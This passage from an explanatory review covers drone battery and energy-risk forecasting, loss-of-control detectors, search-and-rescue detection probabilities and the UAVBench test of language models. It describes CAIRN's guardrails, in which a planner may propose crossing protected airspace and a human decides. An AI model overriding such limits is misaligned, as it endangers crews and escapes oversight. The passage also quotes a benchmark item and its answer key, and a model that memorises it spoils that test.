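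The first decision is a false refusal and the second a false acceptance, although the rival model's average voltage errors were below 1 V. An error of that size matters little when the battery is full, but it can reverse the decision when the voltage is close to 18 V. The comparison shows that an operator should test a battery model on the decisions it leads to, especially near the threshold. It is not enough to establish which type of network is better, since Taye and colleagues designed and trained both.

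The preferred model also has no margin for its own errors. If it predicts a minimum of 18.1 V, the drone continues, even when the model is often wrong by 0.3 V. A conformal margin, calculated from earlier forecast errors, could raise the threshold by a suitable amount, but those errors would have to come from real flights. The network is currently trained and tested on the same battery simulation, so good accuracy shows only that it reproduces the simulation.

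The test also gives the software the drone's new speed, but damage may be harder to describe to the software. The paper mentions a bird strike that damages a propeller, after which the drone needs more power to fly at the same speed. The power formulas use fixed efficiencies, so they would keep underestimating the power needed for the rest of the route. Each new check would start from the drone's actual, lower voltage, which would correct only part of the error. If the damage pushed the cruise current above 70 A, the battery network would also be operating outside its training data, which covers only 50 to 70 A for cruise.

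Frequent checks increase the risk of an unnecessary diversion. A ten-minute flight includes 120 checks, and a single failed check diverts the drone. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 70% of flights that could have been completed safely would end in a diversion. Successive forecasts share most of their errors, so the real figure would be lower. Requiring three failed checks in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would delay a justified diversion by ten seconds.

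Taye and colleagues plan to add wind and battery ageing. Li and colleagues' planner already updates its energy budget from the wind it observes, but its tests used synthetic delivery networks and partly real wind records rather than real flights.

### The worst 5% of flights

A single voltage curve also doesn't show how much worse the flight could go. In *CVaR-based Flight Energy Risk Assessment for Multirotor UAVs*, Choudhry, Moon and colleagues (2021) simulate a mission 1,000 times before takeoff, with varying wind. They then calculate the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95% level, which is the average energy use in the worst 5% of simulations, here 50 of them.

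Suppose two routes each need 75 Wh on average, and 5% of rollouts on each need more than 85 Wh. The worst 50 rollouts average 87 Wh on the sheltered route and 100 Wh on the exposed one. With 90 Wh available, the routes look equally safe by the average and the 85 Wh cutoff, and only the CVaR shows that the exposed route is riskier. The CVaR is also a cautious measure, because if it is no higher than the available energy, at most 5% of the rollouts can run out.

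Choudhry and colleagues apply the CVaR to a risk score instead of the energy itself. With usable battery energy b and energy consumption e, the score for one rollout is

risk = exp(γ / max(b − e, λ)) − 1.

The constant γ sets how steeply the risk score rises as the battery empties, and λ sets the level of remaining energy below which the score stops rising. In the paper's example of a flight among buildings, the battery holds 369 kJ, the average rollout uses 35 kJ, and the CVaR of the score is 0.21. Even the worst 5% of rollouts use only about 36 kJ, a tenth of the battery, but an operator could easily misread 0.21 as a 21% chance of running out. With the example's constants, a drone that never took off would score 0.19, and the score reaches its maximum of 1 when a quarter of the energy is left.

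Unlike the Dallas study, this one tests its energy model on real flights. Choudhry and colleagues trained a network on 114 flights of a delivery drone at different speeds, altitudes and payloads. On 37 other flights, its average error in energy was 5.1%, compared with 7.4% for an established formula. On the ten of these that followed an unfamiliar route, the network's error was 7.4% and the formula's was 9.2%. But the paper does not compare the spread of the 1,000 rollouts with the spread of real flights, and the CVaR depends on that spread. If the simulated wind is too steady, the worst 5% of rollouts will underestimate how much energy a bad flight can use.

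*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a drone that recharges on a moving ground vehicle. The planner limits risk over the whole mission, which matters because small risks on each leg add up. It treats travel times as random and keeps the total chance of running out of charge below a level the user sets, including when it replans in flight. The evidence so far comes from numerical comparisons and simulations.

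### Batteries that wear out

All these forecasts depend on the battery's present capacity. *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes how to estimate it from the voltage and current that an ordinary flight controller records. The researchers ran batteries through simulated takeoffs, steady flight and landings until a cell failed or the capacity fell to 80% of its original value. They measured the remaining capacity with a full discharge after every ten runs, and trained a model to predict those measurements.

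Counting flights or watt-hours would be a poor way to judge a battery's condition, because two drones that have used the same amount of energy can have batteries in different condition. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Specific Battery Health Assessment for Quadrotors Using High-Fidelity Battery Models*, recorded the current during real flights and replayed it in a battery simulation that includes ageing. In the simulation, hovering, vertical and horizontal flight all consumed the battery's usable lithium faster than a constant current with the same average. Vertical manoeuvres also sharply increased electrode damage.

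Researchers have also begun to test voltage models on real flights. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) fits a model to recordings from a four-rotor drone and tests it on whole flights left out of the fitting. Adding a term for sudden increases in load reduced the root-mean-square error from 50 to 32 millivolts. At high load, the 95th-percentile error fell from 162 to 84 millivolts. These results are encouraging for voltage prediction, but forecasting a mission also requires predicting the load, which can be harder.

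### Slower recovery near loss of control

A chipped propeller may bring a drone close to losing control while barely changing the battery's voltage. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Wageningen University looked for a warning in the rotor speeds. PNAS published the work in 2026 as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*.

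A drone's controller is software that corrects small disturbances by adjusting the rotor speeds many times a second. A stable drone recovers from a gust quickly. As the drone gets closer to instability, each recovery takes longer, and at the point of instability the disturbance no longer dies away. Ecologists and climate scientists call this effect critical slowing down, and use it to look for signs that a lake or an ocean current is about to change abruptly.

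Slow recovery makes successive readings more alike. In the simplest case, a disturbance shrinks at a recovery rate r, so that after a time t a fraction exp(−rt) of it remains. If new random disturbances keep arriving, the correlation between one reading and the next is also

correlation = exp(−rt),

where t is the time between readings. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, a recovery rate of 2 per second gives a correlation of 0.82. If the rate falls to 0.5 per second, the correlation rises to 0.95, and as the rate approaches zero, the correlation approaches 1. An engineer can calculate it without a model of the aircraft, and without knowing what has gone wrong.

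A real drone oscillates as it recovers, and filters alter the signal, so the measured correlation does not directly give the recovery rate. Van Beers and colleagues therefore compare the correlation with values from the same drone in good condition.

### Flights with damaged propellers

The main test used an autonomous four-rotor drone weighing about half a kilogram. The researchers damaged the blade tips of one propeller at a time, by 10% or 15%, and had the drone hover, fly circles and trace boxes, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. It completed 247 flights of about a minute each, 50 of them without damage.

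In one example, a drone with 10% propeller damage followed its path almost as well as it did with intact propellers, so checking its position alone would not have revealed the damage. With 15% damage, it occasionally shot upwards out of control in demanding conditions. With 30%, it could no longer fly stably.

For each rotor, the researchers took 500 speed readings per second, subtracted a short moving average to remove slow changes, and calculated the correlation between successive readings over 0.6 seconds. They chose the settings so that this correlation would be around 0.5 for a healthy drone. They took the median correlation for each rotor and flight, and calculated how often a randomly chosen median from a damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone. If damage had no effect on the correlation, this would happen 50% of the time.

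| Position of the damaged propeller | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 59% | 76% |
| Front | 54% | 70% |
| Rear | 64% | 83% |

All the results are statistically significant except the one for front propellers with 10% damage. The rear rotors probably give a clearer signal because the battery sits at the back and makes them work harder. The shifts are small, with a typical increase of 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%.

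The researchers also flew 120 piloted hovering flights with a similar drone whose controller relies less on vibration-sensitive sensors. The correlation again rose with damage, but this drone tolerated far more of it and could hover even with 55% damage. A fixed limit on propeller damage would therefore not suit both controllers, since the same broken propeller can be harmless under one and dangerous under the other.

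Van Beers and colleagues do not report false alarms or missed warnings for these flights, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator sets the alarm at a level that 5% of values from undamaged drones exceed, the alarm would catch about 26% of values at 15% damage and 9% at 10%. A good monitor could do better, because the data include the three intact rotors on each damaged drone, and most of the change occurs in the damaged rotor. Even so, a single flight would often not reveal slight damage.

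The study also leaves out flights that ended in a crash. Its results show that the signal rises with damage, but not that an alarm would have come before a particular accident. The researchers calculated the signal after the flights, although the method is simple enough to run during them. They acknowledge that the signal does not indicate how close the drone is to instability or what is causing the problem. If the drone is already close to instability when an engineer records its healthy values, it may lose control before the signal changes noticeably.

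### Less than a second of warning

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correlation to estimate when a drone will lose control. The method compares recent values of the correlation with two reference patterns, one for normal flight and one for flight close to loss of control. It raises an alarm when the second pattern fits much better.

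To forecast loss of control, the software runs several detectors that look back over different periods, such as 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. As the drone becomes unstable, the 0.3-second detector normally reacts first. If the change continues at a steady pace, the 1.0-second detector should react 0.7 seconds after the first, and the 1.5-second detector 1.2 seconds after the first. The software treats the last alarm as the moment control is lost. If the 1.0-second detector reacts after only 0.35 seconds, the drone is deteriorating twice as fast as expected, and the software halves its estimate of the time left.

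The researchers tested the method on recordings from four drones. Two lost control because the experimenters made them spin extremely fast. The other two shot upwards after vibration or wind disrupted their controllers.

| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms in normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 (56 g) | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo (265 g) | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 (480 g) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
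| DamselFly (510 g) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

The detector missed none of the 91 losses of control. In the one case missing from the table, it raised the alarm before the dangerous spin began. Four neural networks from an earlier study raised the alarm before the spin in 6 to 32 of the same 49 flights. The results for the first two drones may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations, apparently on the same flights. The other two drones are a better test because they reused most of the CineGo's settings, but they lost control only eight times in total.

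For the CineGo, the researchers also replaced the recorded pattern for loss of control with an assumption that the correlation would lie between 0.9 and 1. The detector was just as accurate, although its alarms came slightly later. An operator could therefore set up such a detector without first crashing a drone to collect training data, as a learned classifier would normally require.

The time estimates are less dependable than the alarms. The longest warning was 0.9 seconds. For the smallest drone, warnings averaged 0.44 seconds, but the errors had a standard deviation of 0.52 seconds. For the SuperKnight5, the forecasts were off by 3.1 seconds on average. The method also cannot anticipate a collision or a part that breaks suddenly, because the drone's recovery doesn't slow before either one.

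The 5 false alarms in 31 normal flights are a more serious problem for everyday use. If a delivery drone loses control once in 1,000 flights and the detector raises a false alarm in 16% of the others, it will produce about 160 false alarms for every real one. Ordinary deliveries would probably cause fewer, since many of these test flights involved violent manoeuvres. The SuperKnight5's false alarm was also partly justified, because it followed rotor-speed oscillations that often led to loss of control on that drone.

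How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on how the drone responds. The small drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second, so 0.44 seconds is long enough for it to ease out of a turn or slow a spin. These maneuvers do little harm if the alarm is false. An emergency landing prevents the delivery and may endanger people on the ground, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a correlation that stays high for several minutes. The detector doesn't trigger either response, and the researchers leave the design of a response to future work.

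## Search drones and the risk of calling an area empty

The monitors in the previous section check whether a drone can keep flying. A search drone can pass all of these checks, complete its route and still miss the person it is looking for. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes 255 simulated missions in which drones looked for fires, road accidents or oil spills. The drones failed to report the incident in 11 missions. In five of these, the route never passed near the incident, and in the other six, a drone flew over it without raising an alarm. The researchers could count these failures because they had placed every incident themselves, but in a real search, a drone's report is the same whether it missed a person or the area was empty.

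A search team therefore needs to know the probability of detection as well as whether the drone can complete its mission. *Search Probability Theory*, a set of training slides for mountain rescuers, defines the probability of detection as the chance that a search will detect a clue if the clue is in the area. The same definition applies to detecting a person.

### What an empty search proves

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the person is in the area, and D the probability of detection. If the drone finds nothing, either the person is there and the drone missed them, with probability p(1 − D), or the person is elsewhere, with probability 1 − p. The probability that the person is in the area after all is then

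p(1 − D) / (1 − pD).

With p at 50% and D at 90%, this is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If D is really 60%, it is 0.20/0.70, or 29%.

Suppose the other 50% is divided equally among four more areas. Software that assumes 90% detection now puts the chance that the person is in the first area at 9%, and in each of the others at 23%, so it spends two hours searching those four, at half an hour per flight, before returning to the first. With the correct figure, the chance is still 29% for the first area and 18% for each of the others. The best next flight is over the first area again, with a 17% chance of finding the person, against 11% in any other area. This assumes that a second pass is as likely to detect the person as the first, which may be wrong if a tree hides the person from the direction of the first pass.

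The error also affects the decision to stop searching. If the person is somewhere in the five areas, the software calculates a 10% chance that flying over each area once will miss them, but the real chance is 40%. A team that stops after five empty flights would abandon a person who is in the search area four times as often as it expects.

### What the probability of detection depends on

Search planners often estimate D with a formula from the 1940s. Slides by the Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012) give it as

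D = 1 − e^(−coverage),

where coverage is the area searched divided by the area assigned. The area searched is the length of the flight path times the sweep width, a measure of how well a given sensor detects a given object in given conditions. A coverage of 2.3 gives 90% detection. If the real sweep width is only 40% of the planned one, coverage falls to 0.92 and detection to 60%, which is the error in the example above.

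Sweep widths have to come from experiments. In *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a report for the US Coast Guard, Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) found no sign that anyone had comprehensively applied search theory to land searches, and called for experiments to measure sweep widths. In *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*, Nilsen describes the Norwegian police's working rules for drones with thermal cameras, which the police developed from practical tests.

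| Factor | Effect on detection | Police practice |
|---|---|---|
| Height | At 100 m, a person's shoulders span only 5 or 6 pixels | Start at 100 m |
| Speed | The pilot needs time to scan the whole screen | 2 to 5 m/s |
| Vegetation | Trees block the view from some directions | One or two passes over open ground, two to four over denser vegetation |
| Light and heat | Sun-warmed rocks, thick clothing or a sleeping bag can mask a body's heat | Switch to a colour camera if thermal contrast is poor |
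| Observer | Untrained pilots look mainly at the upper centre of the screen | Scan the edges and corners too |

These rules limit how much ground a drone can search, so a drone with enough energy to cross a forest can still have far too little to search it properly. At 3 m/s, with flight lines 50 m apart, a half-hour flight covers about 0.27 km² once, or less than 0.07 km² if the drone searches the same ground four times. Turns and the trip out reduce both figures.

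### From test images to real terrain

*Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian field trial that measured how many hidden volunteers professional crews could find. On 28 drone flights, the crews found on average 93% of the volunteers in open terrain, 96% in medium vegetation and 73% in dense spruce forest. The results in dense forest varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If a team starts with a 50% probability that a missing person is in an area of dense forest and finds no one, that probability should fall to 21%. Using the open-terrain detection rate would wrongly lower it to 7%. The trial took place at 9 to 15 °C, temperatures at which a human body stands out well in a thermal image.

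Those crews had people watching the screen. Software that looks for people without a human viewer has so far lost more of its accuracy outside the test set. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on Učka mountain in Croatia. The researchers trained a detector on photographs of about 28 people taken in July 2024, then flew autonomous searches over 78 volunteers that October. The table shows recall, the share of people in the images that the detector found.

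| Ground covered by one pixel | July images | October, mission 1 | October, mission 2 | October, mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 cm | 98% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 96% | 71% | 51% | 67% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95% | 68% | 37% | 38% |
| 2.5–3.0 cm | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| 3.0–3.5 cm | 88% | 37% | – | – |

The third mission provides little evidence because its images contained only seven labelled sightings. In July, the volunteers had mostly walked in groups along one path, so the detector had been exposed to few kinds of background. It was also foggy in October.

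The drone's search software used the July figures to calculate how much of the search was complete. It adds up the detection rate at each point over time and applies the same exponential formula as above. If it calculates that a search is 90% complete using a recall of 96%, but the real recall is 51%, the formula gives only 71% with the real recall. Dumenčić and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their predictions agreed with the results, because predicted and actual detections rose in a similar way, but they could make that comparison for only one of the five flights.

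*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) shows how much a result depends on the choice of test images. A small thermal detector found 32.7% of people when its training and test images came from the same recordings, but only 12.3% when the test images came from recordings kept out of training. A standard detector, YOLO11n, did better, but found only 45% of people in colour photographs from 15 unfamiliar mountain locations. It also produced 0.87 false alarms per image, although the researchers had set it for 0.5.

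They then filmed one person at a new site and counted how often that person was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates. At a height of 117 m, the best YOLO11n setting included a walker in red on pale gravel 92% of the time. For a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, the rate was 0% to 7.5% at heights of 60 m and above. With a bright vest, it reached 100% at 90 m. The samples are small and come from a single site, and the clips differ in several ways at once. Still, searchers could plausibly be looking for an injured hiker in a brown jacket, and an average recall would greatly overstate the chance of finding them.

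There are few results from actual searches. In *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Manzini (2023) found only three incidents in which teams had used such software, and it led them to the missing person in only one, in Poland in 2021. Venkat and Anjali describe a 2023 search in Japan in which a detector with 84% recall on test images produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames and missed members of the search team.

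Venkat and Anjali also describe an earlier system that detects people in forest better by combining thermal images from many positions to see past leaves. It found 38 of 42 hidden people, but it flew at about 1 m/s and covered only 0.06 km² in eight flights.

Some planners already use lower figures. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026), which simulates searches based on three real cases from Yosemite, assumes that a drone searching the person's location has about a 40% chance of detecting them. At that rate, if the probability that the person is in an area starts at 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to 38%.

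### Guardrails around a language model's search plan

A search also produces clues, such as a dropped hat, that few detectors can interpret. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a system that uses a language model to interpret clues and limits what the drones may do with the model's answer. CAIRN assigns probabilities to five search strategies instead of keeping a map of where the person might be. Four strategies focus on trails, shelters, waterways and terrain contours, and the fifth covers the region around the last known position.

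When a drone finds an object, the system goes through these steps:

1. Image software identifies the object.
2. The language model compares it with the description of the missing person and rates its relevance.
3. The model proposes a strategy and a list of tasks, using stored advice from search manuals.
4. Separate language-model agents check the plan for safety, ethical and legal problems.
5. The system decides whether to ask a person, and then updates the probabilities.

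The update multiplies the probability of the strategy that a clue supports by 1 + γ, then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%. The number γ combines the clue's relevance with the confidence in its identification and interpretation. Each rating counts as 0.8 if high, 0.4 if medium and 0.1 if low. A red hat in a lake, with high ratings throughout, gives a γ of 0.8. If the region search has a probability of 65% and the waterways search 12%, the hat raises the waterways search to 20% and lowers the region search to 59%. The researchers chose these weights by judgement, so the results are not calibrated probabilities.

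If a strategy finds nothing after the drones have covered more than a minimum share of its area, such as 60%, the paper suggests setting γ to minus the share covered. This assumes the drones would have seen the person anywhere they flew over. If they cover 90% of the region search's area without finding the person, its probability falls from 65% to 16%, and waterways becomes the most probable strategy at 29%. But if the drones have a 60% chance of detecting a person in the area they cover, the region search's probability should still be 46%. A language model with better benchmark scores would not correct this, because the error is in the update rule.

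The system decides when to ask for human approval using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread across strategies. If one strategy dominates, the drones may act on a clue within that strategy but need approval to switch to a less likely one. If several strategies are about equally likely, the drones may switch among them and only have to notify the operator. The system also queues a proposed task for review if the task would use too many resources for its expected benefit. A two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, for example, would need no approval.

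These rules can stop the drones from changing plans hastily, but they do little to stop them from sticking with a wrong plan. If false confidence has made the wrong strategy dominant, the drones can keep following it without asking anyone.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation, with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission they describe in detail, the system rejected irrelevant objects such as a pair of spectacles. After finding the hat, it asked an operator to approve moving the search to the lake, and it found the child on the shore. They report that the system behaved as expected, but they give no success rate and don't compare it with an ordinary grid search.

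In a follow-up, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, the same group (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing map. Their software ranks the possible search areas using estimates of where the person could have walked in the time available and which features, such as trails, would have attracted them. It accepts a language model's proposal if the area ranks high enough, rejects it if the area ranks very low, and otherwise alerts an operator.

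In 350 tests based on ten invented or partly real searches, the language model recognised 47 of 50 relevant clues and rejected all ten irrelevant ones. For clues in plausible places, the map-based check approved 53% of the resulting plans, referred 43% to a person and rejected 5%. For remote clues, it approved 26%, referred 30% and rejected 44%. The check therefore responds to distance and terrain, but the tests did not measure whether the approved plans would have found anyone.

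Approvals rose when the software first updated the map with the clue. This makes sense if the clue is genuine, since the person must have been there. But the language model decides which clues are relevant enough to change the map. If it mistakes a stranger's glove for the child's, the map will shift towards the glove, and the check will then approve a search around it. The check is therefore no longer independent of the model it is meant to test.

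### Waiting for an analysis or flying on

Each language-model stage in CAIRN took 30 to 45 seconds, so its five reasoning stages need about three minutes per clue. During that time the drone can either hover, which uses energy, or fly on and perhaps have to come back. *Using Machine Learning to Take Stay-or-Go Decisions in Data-driven Drone Missions* (Polychronis, Pournaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for a drone that photographs a series of points and must act at some of them, for example by dropping a first-aid kit.

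Let the analysis take time A and the flight back take time R. Waiting wastes A if the analysis finds nothing. Flying on costs an extra R if it finds something. With a probability q that the drone will have to act, flying on is faster on average when

qR < (1 − q)A, or q < A / (A + R).

In the study, A is 10 seconds and the drone flies at 4 m/s, so it is up to 40 m away when the result arrives. If the return also takes 10 seconds, the drone should fly on whenever q is below 50%. Stopping and turning make the return somewhat longer, which lowers that limit.

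Because q is unknown, Polychronis and colleagues had the drone learn from earlier missions over the same 81 points. In simulation, q ranged from 20% to 80% and changed between missions. With their three best methods, the median mission took at most 2.7% longer than with a method given the true probabilities. An older regression-based method took 4% to 9% longer. This kind of learning is better suited to repeated missions, such as weekly farm inspections, than to a single search for a lost hiker.

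A search for one person also has a much lower q. With 81 equally likely points, q is about 1% at each, so the drone should nearly always fly on. False alarms change this because each one calls the drone back unnecessarily. The formula also assumes that the analysis is correct. If the analysis misses the person, the drone loses no time, so an operator who judged the drone by mission time alone would reward a poor detector.

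### Whether to fly a risky rescue

There is a case for taking more risk in a rescue than in a delivery, because the missing person may die if a search drone refuses a doubtful flight, whereas a parcel drone's refusal delays a delivery. The acceptance threshold from the first section is L/(B + L), where B is the benefit of success and L the loss from failure. If success is worth 19 times as much as the drone, the threshold is 5% instead of the 95% used for deliveries. B is smaller when a flight is unlikely to find anyone, but the threshold would usually stay low because a life is worth so much more than a drone.

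The formula also counts refusal as zero, which is often wrong in a rescue because people may have to walk into dangerous terrain if the drone stays on the ground. The presentation *Integration of drones in Norwegian SAR operations* (2025) lists lower risk to personnel as one reason to use drones.

The main argument against a low threshold is that L can include a life too. A team that loses its only drone tonight cannot search with it tomorrow. Suppose the drone has a 50% chance of completing a flight in tonight's storm and a 95% chance in the morning. The person is in the area with a probability of 50%, detection is 60% likely, and a failed flight loses the drone before it finds anything. If s is the person's chance of surviving the night, the chances of finding them alive are

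fly tonight, and again in the morning if possible: 0.15 + 0.057s

wait until morning: 0.285s.

Flying tonight is better if s, the person's chance of surviving the night, is below about 66%. But if the drone's real chance of completing tonight's flight is 30%, the limit falls to about 36%. If s is 50%, false confidence would therefore lead the team to fly when it should wait. Accurate self-assessment is no less important when the threshold is lower.

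Risk to other people is harder to justify. Drones may share the sky with rescue helicopters, and Norwegian guidelines separate them by height, area or time. A drone that strays from its assigned space endangers a helicopter crew, and rescuers may put themselves at risk to recover one that has crashed. In the Norwegian trial, strong wind roughly halved the drones' flight time on two of the three days, so such wind is an ordinary condition for a search.

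CAIRN lets people settle part of this conflict. In one example, the planner proposes crossing protected airspace to look for survivors of a capsized boat. The legal agent might object, while the ethical agent might find the violation justified. If the agents cannot agree, a human operator decides. But no agent can override the battery reserve or the other fixed limits, even to save a life. This prevents a persuasive but mistaken language model from using up the reserve. It also prevents the drone from staying above an injured person until its battery runs out, though a rescuer might reasonably want it to stay.

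The case for a lower threshold for flying is strongest when only the drone is at risk and either a replacement is available or the person is unlikely to survive a delay. This should not lower the standard for calling an area empty. A flight through fog may be worth attempting with a 20% probability of detection, but if it finds nothing, a 50% chance that the person is there falls only to 44%. If the team instead records a 90% probability of detection, the flight could do more harm than a refusal to fly, because other searchers would look elsewhere even if the person is there.

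## Language models that decide what a drone should do

In CAIRN, the search system described above, a language model interprets clues while fixed rules limit what the drones may do. Other designs let the model choose whether the drone should continue the mission, return to base or request human help. In making this choice, the model judges whether the mission is feasible, but it works from a written description instead of simulating the flight or calculating the battery's voltage.

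*AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework for drones controlled by language models, turns such choices into flight commands in a repeating cycle:

1. The software gives the model a text that contains the mission, the available skills, a summary of the sensor data, the drone's state and its actions so far.
2. The model outputs one skill and its settings, such as flying to a particular point.
3. A separate program checks this output before the drone acts on it.
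4. The software adds the result to the text and asks for the next step.

The autopilot works below this cycle and keeps the aircraft stable by making hundreds of corrections a second. A slow answer from the model therefore doesn't make the drone fall, but it can leave the drone following an outdated plan.

How well a language model decides depends on the text it is given. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, warns that language models do not represent flight dynamics, propulsion energy or wind as precisely as flight requires. For the 8 km delivery in the first section, an extra 1 m/s of headwind raised the energy needed from 89 to 101 Wh. A model could decide correctly if another program calculated those figures and added them to the text. Without them, the model would have little basis for telling the two cases apart, since both are flights into a moderate wind.

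### Two thousand questions about drone missions

*UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) tests whether language models choose sensible actions in written drone scenarios. Language models generated its 50,000 scenarios and 50,000 multiple-choice questions, which cover ten kinds of reasoning, including aerodynamics, airspace rules, energy management and ethics. Researchers usually test models on a validated set of 2,000 questions, each with seven options.

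Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, calculated overall scores from the original study's released answers. They also tested smaller models that a drone might be able to carry. Eleven were generative models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, LFM2, Granite, Llama and Gemma families, tested in 20 configurations. A generative model writes text, and another program extracts the chosen letter from it. The other four were structured decision models, which output a probability for each option so that the software can take the most probable one.

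| Model or strategy | Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 14.29% |
| Always answering C | – | 25.30% |
| GLiDE 0.4B | Small decision model | 66.30% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Best small generative model | 70.20% |
| GLiDE 0.8B | Small decision model | 73.15% |
| Liquid d1 2B | Small decision model | 74.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Large hosted model, original study | 76.75% |
| H2O Lightning 4B | Best small decision model | 77.65% |
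| GPT-5 Chat | Large hosted model, original study | 80.15% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Large hosted model, original study | 80.35% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Best model in the original study | 83.55% |

H2O Lightning has about 4 billion parameters and scores within six percentage points of a model with 235 billion. The comparison is approximate because the original study ran its models through hosted services and extracted answers from their text more leniently. Michelson and colleagues also caution that the decision models may outperform the small generative models partly because their answer format forces them to pick one of the seven options.

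An overall score can hide weaknesses in the areas that determine whether a mission is feasible. Gemma answered 95% of the security questions correctly but only 47% of the aerodynamics questions. Ferrag and colleagues report that the models they tested still had difficulty with energy management and ethical decisions.

### A search in a strengthening crosswind

One question describes a fixed-wing drone flying a search-and-rescue grid near an airport. The crosswind gets stronger with altitude, satellite positioning is degraded, and the battery has a 30% reserve. The model must choose the action that keeps the search efficient and safe.

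Two of the seven options break explicit limits. Climbing to 180 m would exceed the 150 m ceiling, and descending to 25 m would take the drone below the 30 m floor. Returning immediately is plausible, but the correct answer in the key is D, descending to 60 m and adjusting the grid spacing. Descending takes the drone out of the strongest wind. It also narrows the strip of ground that the camera covers, so the flight lines have to be closer together.

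A model can choose D by elimination, without forecasting whether the search will succeed. Suppose the drone descends from 120 m to 60 m. Its camera then covers a strip half as wide, so searching the remaining area takes twice as much flying. If 15 minutes of searching remained before the descent, about 30 minutes remain after it. To forecast whether the battery will last that long, the model would have to estimate the power the drone draws, the wind at 60 m and the distance home.

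The right decision also depends on the stakes, as the acceptance threshold in the first section shows. A drone with an 80% chance of finishing the search and getting home should return under the 95% threshold used for parcel deliveries, but continue under the 5% threshold used in the rescue example. Only one of these decisions is correct in the answer key.

In Ferrag and colleagues' procedure, a language model writes each question with its options, correct answer and explanation. Automatic checks then confirm that the format is valid, but the answers are not tested in flight. Earlier checks examine the scenario, including whether the route stays inside the permitted area. The paper gives a formula for whether the battery holds enough energy, but its validation procedure does not list this as a check. Michelson and colleagues point out that the label D does not show that 60 m would be safe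 in that airspace.

Like any accuracy figure, the score also counts all wrong answers equally. But climbing to 180 m is a worse mistake than returning immediately, because it takes the drone into forbidden airspace near an airport rather than only ending a search.

### A probability of the wrong event

Decision models output probabilities, which seems to make them well suited to self-assessment. But Michelson and colleagues have not measured how well calibrated these probabilities are, and they warn against taking them at face value.

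Even perfect calibration on this test would not show that a model can judge whether the drone will complete its mission. A probability of 0.9 for option D is the model's estimate that D is the correct option, not that a drone descending to 60 m will complete the search. An engineer could ask the model directly whether the aircraft will complete the mission, then test the calibration of its answers. Some decision models accept such yes-or-no questions, but neither this study nor the other two tests described below scored such a forecast.

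Some of these models also return a separate number labelled "confidence", which is easy to misread. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five other decision models on tasks unrelated to drones and found that this number only measures how concentrated the probabilities are. Under the formula the smaller models use, if one of seven options has a probability of 0.9 and the other six share the remaining 0.1 equally, the confidence is 0.74, however often the model is right.

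Moving a model to a different computer can also change its probabilities. Michelson and colleagues ran H2O Lightning on a Mac and on a small Qualcomm board of the kind used in robots. On 100 questions, it gave the same answer on both machines 97 times and was right 80 times on each. But on 32 of the questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A shift that large would turn a probability of 0.97 on the desktop into 0.80 on the aircraft, so engineers would need to check calibration on the aircraft's own computer.

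The same applies to generative models' answers. LFM2 2.6B scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but its answers differed on 224 of 1,999 questions. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the overall scores don't reflect most of these differences.

The board was also slow. A typical answer took about 4 seconds with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 6 seconds with LFM2 2.6B and 17 seconds with H2O Lightning. In 17 seconds, a fixed-wing drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 250 m. Such delays may be acceptable for an occasional decision about whether to continue a search, but they are far too long for responding to the loss-of-control warnings described earlier, which came less than a second before the loss. The other three decision models produced no answers on the board because their software could not be converted faithfully or would not run there.

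### An order to fly 50 kilometres

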